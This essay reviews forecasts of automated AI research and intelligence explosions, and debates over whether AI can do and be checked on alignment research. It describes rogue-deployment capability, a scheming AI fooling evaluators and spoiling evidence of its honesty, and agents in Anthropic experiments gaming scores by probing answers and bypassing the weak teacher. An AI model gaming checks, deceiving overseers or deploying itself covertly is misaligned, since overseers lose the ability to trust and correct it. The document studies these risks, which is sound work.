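All six authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) will follow before 2028. Several of the methods use the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted date in the last row moved later when the authors also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

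The short step from SAR to TED-AI matters more for the interval than the date of either. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its results don't cover this step. The step might need data from other fields that more machine learning cannot supply. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments, as opposed to training, may explain part of the acceleration. In that case, progress would still depend on how quickly companies can get more chips.

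Davidson's reaction falls between these two. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he treats the study as strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. A company can reach full automation quickly even if r is below 1.

### AI's research taste

AI still seems to lack the research taste that a SAR needs. When METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. It did complete some hard software tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. Even so, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

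These results are consistent with METR's larger study, in which AI mostly helped people do research and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. They are evidence against a SAR in early 2027, but weaker evidence against one in late 2027, because Anthropic's researchers also described "signs of life" in more autonomous work.

### How close AI is to being able to take over

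Much less evidence bears on the second milestone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

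If the risk is low because AI capabilities are limited, faster capabilities research weakens the main protection. Some of the relevant abilities have already appeared in a weak form. METR investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

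A small rogue deployment is far short of a takeover, since people could find it and shut it down. But it shows that AI can develop some of the skills needed for a takeover before a SAR exists. Agents that can write code and manage other agents are useful to a research team, and the same skills would help them hide from that team. The milestones could therefore come close together even if r is low, because AI may make much of the progress towards takeover capability before it fully automates research.

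### What researchers expect

Machine-learning researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously well before METR's study. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A majority gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly right.

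Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems that are best at research for internal use. If they do, the interval could begin without the public knowing.

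## Whether alignment research can be handed to AI systems and checked

Even a long interval would help little if AI systems did only poor alignment research in it, or if people could not tell the good work from the bad. The big AI companies plan to hand over much of the work anyway. Most of the debate about whether they should is over how well people can check what the AI systems produce.

### What the companies plan

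OpenAI's Superalignment team once aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. In October 2025, the company set itself new deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher", according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its AI "intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The paper gives March 2028 as the date for the full researcher. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that OpenAI's research staff worked. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful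 tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports a more general complaint that the companies' talk of self-improving AI mostly describes the automation of coding. OpenAI's November figures don't fit that complaint well. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The intern is probably real, but OpenAI's definition leaves out choosing the problem, which is a large part of alignment research.

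OpenAI expects the full automated researcher to work on alignment too, though it admits it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has held back from making its models better at mathematics research because automated AI and alignment research seem more urgent. He also thinks anyone is unlikely to develop a good theory of how AI systems generalize to situations unlike their training without help from more powerful AI.

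Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds Pachocki's argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against the dangers of other smart models. But Pachocki also hopes slowdowns become common and believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026. Wen, Qiu and other safety researchers at Anthropic have a more modest plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they want to give AI the well-specified problems so that people have more time for the vague and risky ones that need human judgement.

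In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little time to notice problems and respond. AI may therefore have to take on more of the safety work. They say developers could adapt their methods to build an automated safety researcher, though this is not the methods' main purpose.

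Researchers at Forethought would have automated researchers work on more than alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress in a decade would also bring new weapons, opportunities for small groups to seize power, and questions about the moral status of digital minds. Some of these problems would need answers before a trustworthy superintelligence existed to ask. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), their colleagues Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose developing the most helpful AI applications sooner, for instance by collecting training data for them early. In a fast intelligence explosion, having such a tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal. But answers to these problems are mostly harder to check than alignment experiments, so the proposal depends even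 more on people's ability to judge them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that no AI output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before they used it. Christiano responded the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. He also expected that AI systems would suggest ideas, find faults in them and propose fixes well before the systems became catastrophically dangerous.

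Yudkowsky thinks alignment is an exception. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he imagined an AI that offers a plan for aligning a superintelligence, along with predictions of how the new system will behave while it is still too weak to hurt anyone. The predictions come true, but when people make the system powerful enough that their safety depends on the plan, the plan fails. If the people checking the AI's work are easy to fool, a more capable AI just gets better at fooling them.

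Yudkowsky can accept that checking work is usually easier than producing it, because his argument only requires that in alignment the decisive test comes too late. Carlsmith's observation that alignment researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is good gives Yudkowsky some support. But for Christiano's argument, it may be enough that people can recognize many small improvements, with AI helping them look for faults, even if they couldn't recognize a complete solution. A lot then depends on how much of alignment research comes in pieces that people can check.

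### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith says developers should aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, though people could still supervise it.

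He chose this target because building such an AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the alignment MVP, and then use it to finish the job much faster. If they could not, the alignment MVP might still be within reach.

He also expects that any AI able to make people lose control would be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control. MIRI could agree with this and reply that the time would be too short to use.

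Carlsmith then returns to his earlier objections to his own proposal. Bad evaluation can ruin the work of an AI with no hidden aims, because the AI may tell reviewers what they already believe, cheat on whatever measure they use, or submit work that nobody knows how to judge. He also worries about sabotage and about too little time and investment, and he adds that developers have few examples of good alignment research to train AIs on.

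When a company restricts its most dangerous model, the freed computing power does not automatically go to its alignment researchers, which bears on the worry about investment. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

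Most of the essay is about evaluation. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
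| "Conceptual research" | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether the whole case for a model's safety holds together |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a poor one of judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. He is more worried about the conceptual part, which he assumes building a safe superintelligence will also require.

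He would automate the experiments first and use them to improve the checking. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find them. Thousands of such experiments would show which methods of checking work when somebody knows the right answer, and how far they still work as questions get harder.

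Researchers can also study the AI that produced the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, though the same alibi from a superintelligence would be worthless. If researchers can show that an AI is honestly trying to do good research, they don't have to catch every trick in its results. But a scheming AI would also try to spoil the evidence about its honesty.

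### Why capabilities research may be automated first

AI may master capabilities research before alignment research because capabilities research is easier to score. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones.

Carlsmith partly answers this concern by arguing that capabilities researchers also have to interpret confusing results and choose between experiments. Poor evaluation would therefore slow them down too, and their companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Better ways of supervising AI in biology or software should also help in alignment. Alignment experiments often need less computing power as well, which would be an advantage if the supply of chips limits the pace of research.

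But he sees problems with relying on this. A mistake in capabilities research usually means a failed training run, whereas a mistake in the case for a model's safety may leave nobody able to try again. Companies may also put off automating the other sciences until late in an intelligence explosion. Or they may train AI on measurable tasks until it is so generally capable that it can do the unmeasurable ones too, and by then it is more likely to be scheming. This route is the most worrying, because it is close to how companies already train their models and would produce the useful alignment researcher and the dangerous AI at about the same time.

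### How AI could get a safety assessment wrong without scheming

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has since published a detailed challenge to Carlsmith's optimism about experiments. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the first AI agents to do research are not scheming. In their scenario, each generation of agents helps people study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

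Researchers cannot put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results tell them about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even an apparently simple job, such as testing another model for bad behaviour, involves many of these tasks. The agent doing the testing has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation, and what counts as a bad result.

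Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes in alignment research to be harder to find than people's. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Some may be errors no person would make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry.

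An assessment can even be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose that somebody starts with even odds on whether a new agent is scheming, and that ten papers each report a result twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming

If all ten papers depend on one shared assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, or about a 33% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all rely on one theory of how AI personalities work. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

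Other sciences correct such errors over time, as physics did when it gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light. In alignment, the correction might come only after somebody has deployed a misaligned AI. This argument is strongest for systems that could take over. Earlier on, people could survive a wrong assessment and learn from it, but only if they noticed the mistake, and a new agent that was scheming would try to keep them from noticing.

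Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI for these judgements. Developers can train it on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, or they can break a hard judgement into easier parts. Neither approach is ready, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task they cannot grade, and existing methods of breaking up a problem lack a good way to combine uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence.

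They therefore propose experiments where somebody already knows the answer. Non-experts could use agents to redo research completed after the agents' training cutoff. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Carlsmith wants much the same experiments, so the two sides disagree more about how well the experiments will go than about what to do next.

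### AI agents at work on alignment

Anthropic has already tried handing over a real problem. Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The weak model labels examples, partly wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

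(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's wrong labels did not hurt its performance. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from a different research direction and sharing results on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

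The agents had some advantages, including far more working hours and unlimited submissions for scoring. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but a method that closes most of the gap between two tiny models may still do nothing for a large one.

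These results support both sides of the argument about checking. The researchers needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, as Christiano would expect. But the agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On the coding problems, agents bypassed the weak teacher by running the programs to see which were right. The researchers caught these tricks, but each time they patched one, the agents found others. The researchers had chosen this problem partly because it had a clear score, and cheating may be harder to catch on problems without one.

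Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten, and on those seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts.

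The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the training may have made the models worse at following instructions, since their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 points in half of them. The experiment's check on general ability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. A chain of AI researchers would have to repeat this step. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is the most encouraging result so far for handing alignment research to AI systems, but Sonnet 5 was training the model to do well on that same audit, and the early version had already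 had some alignment training. Bowkis and colleagues would also question how much we can learn from a good audit score about a model that could do real damage.

The agents could try so many ideas because each took only about half an hour of training on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after an AI has been working for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. If each trial took five days, only about 36 could run one after another in a six-month interval, however many agents were available.
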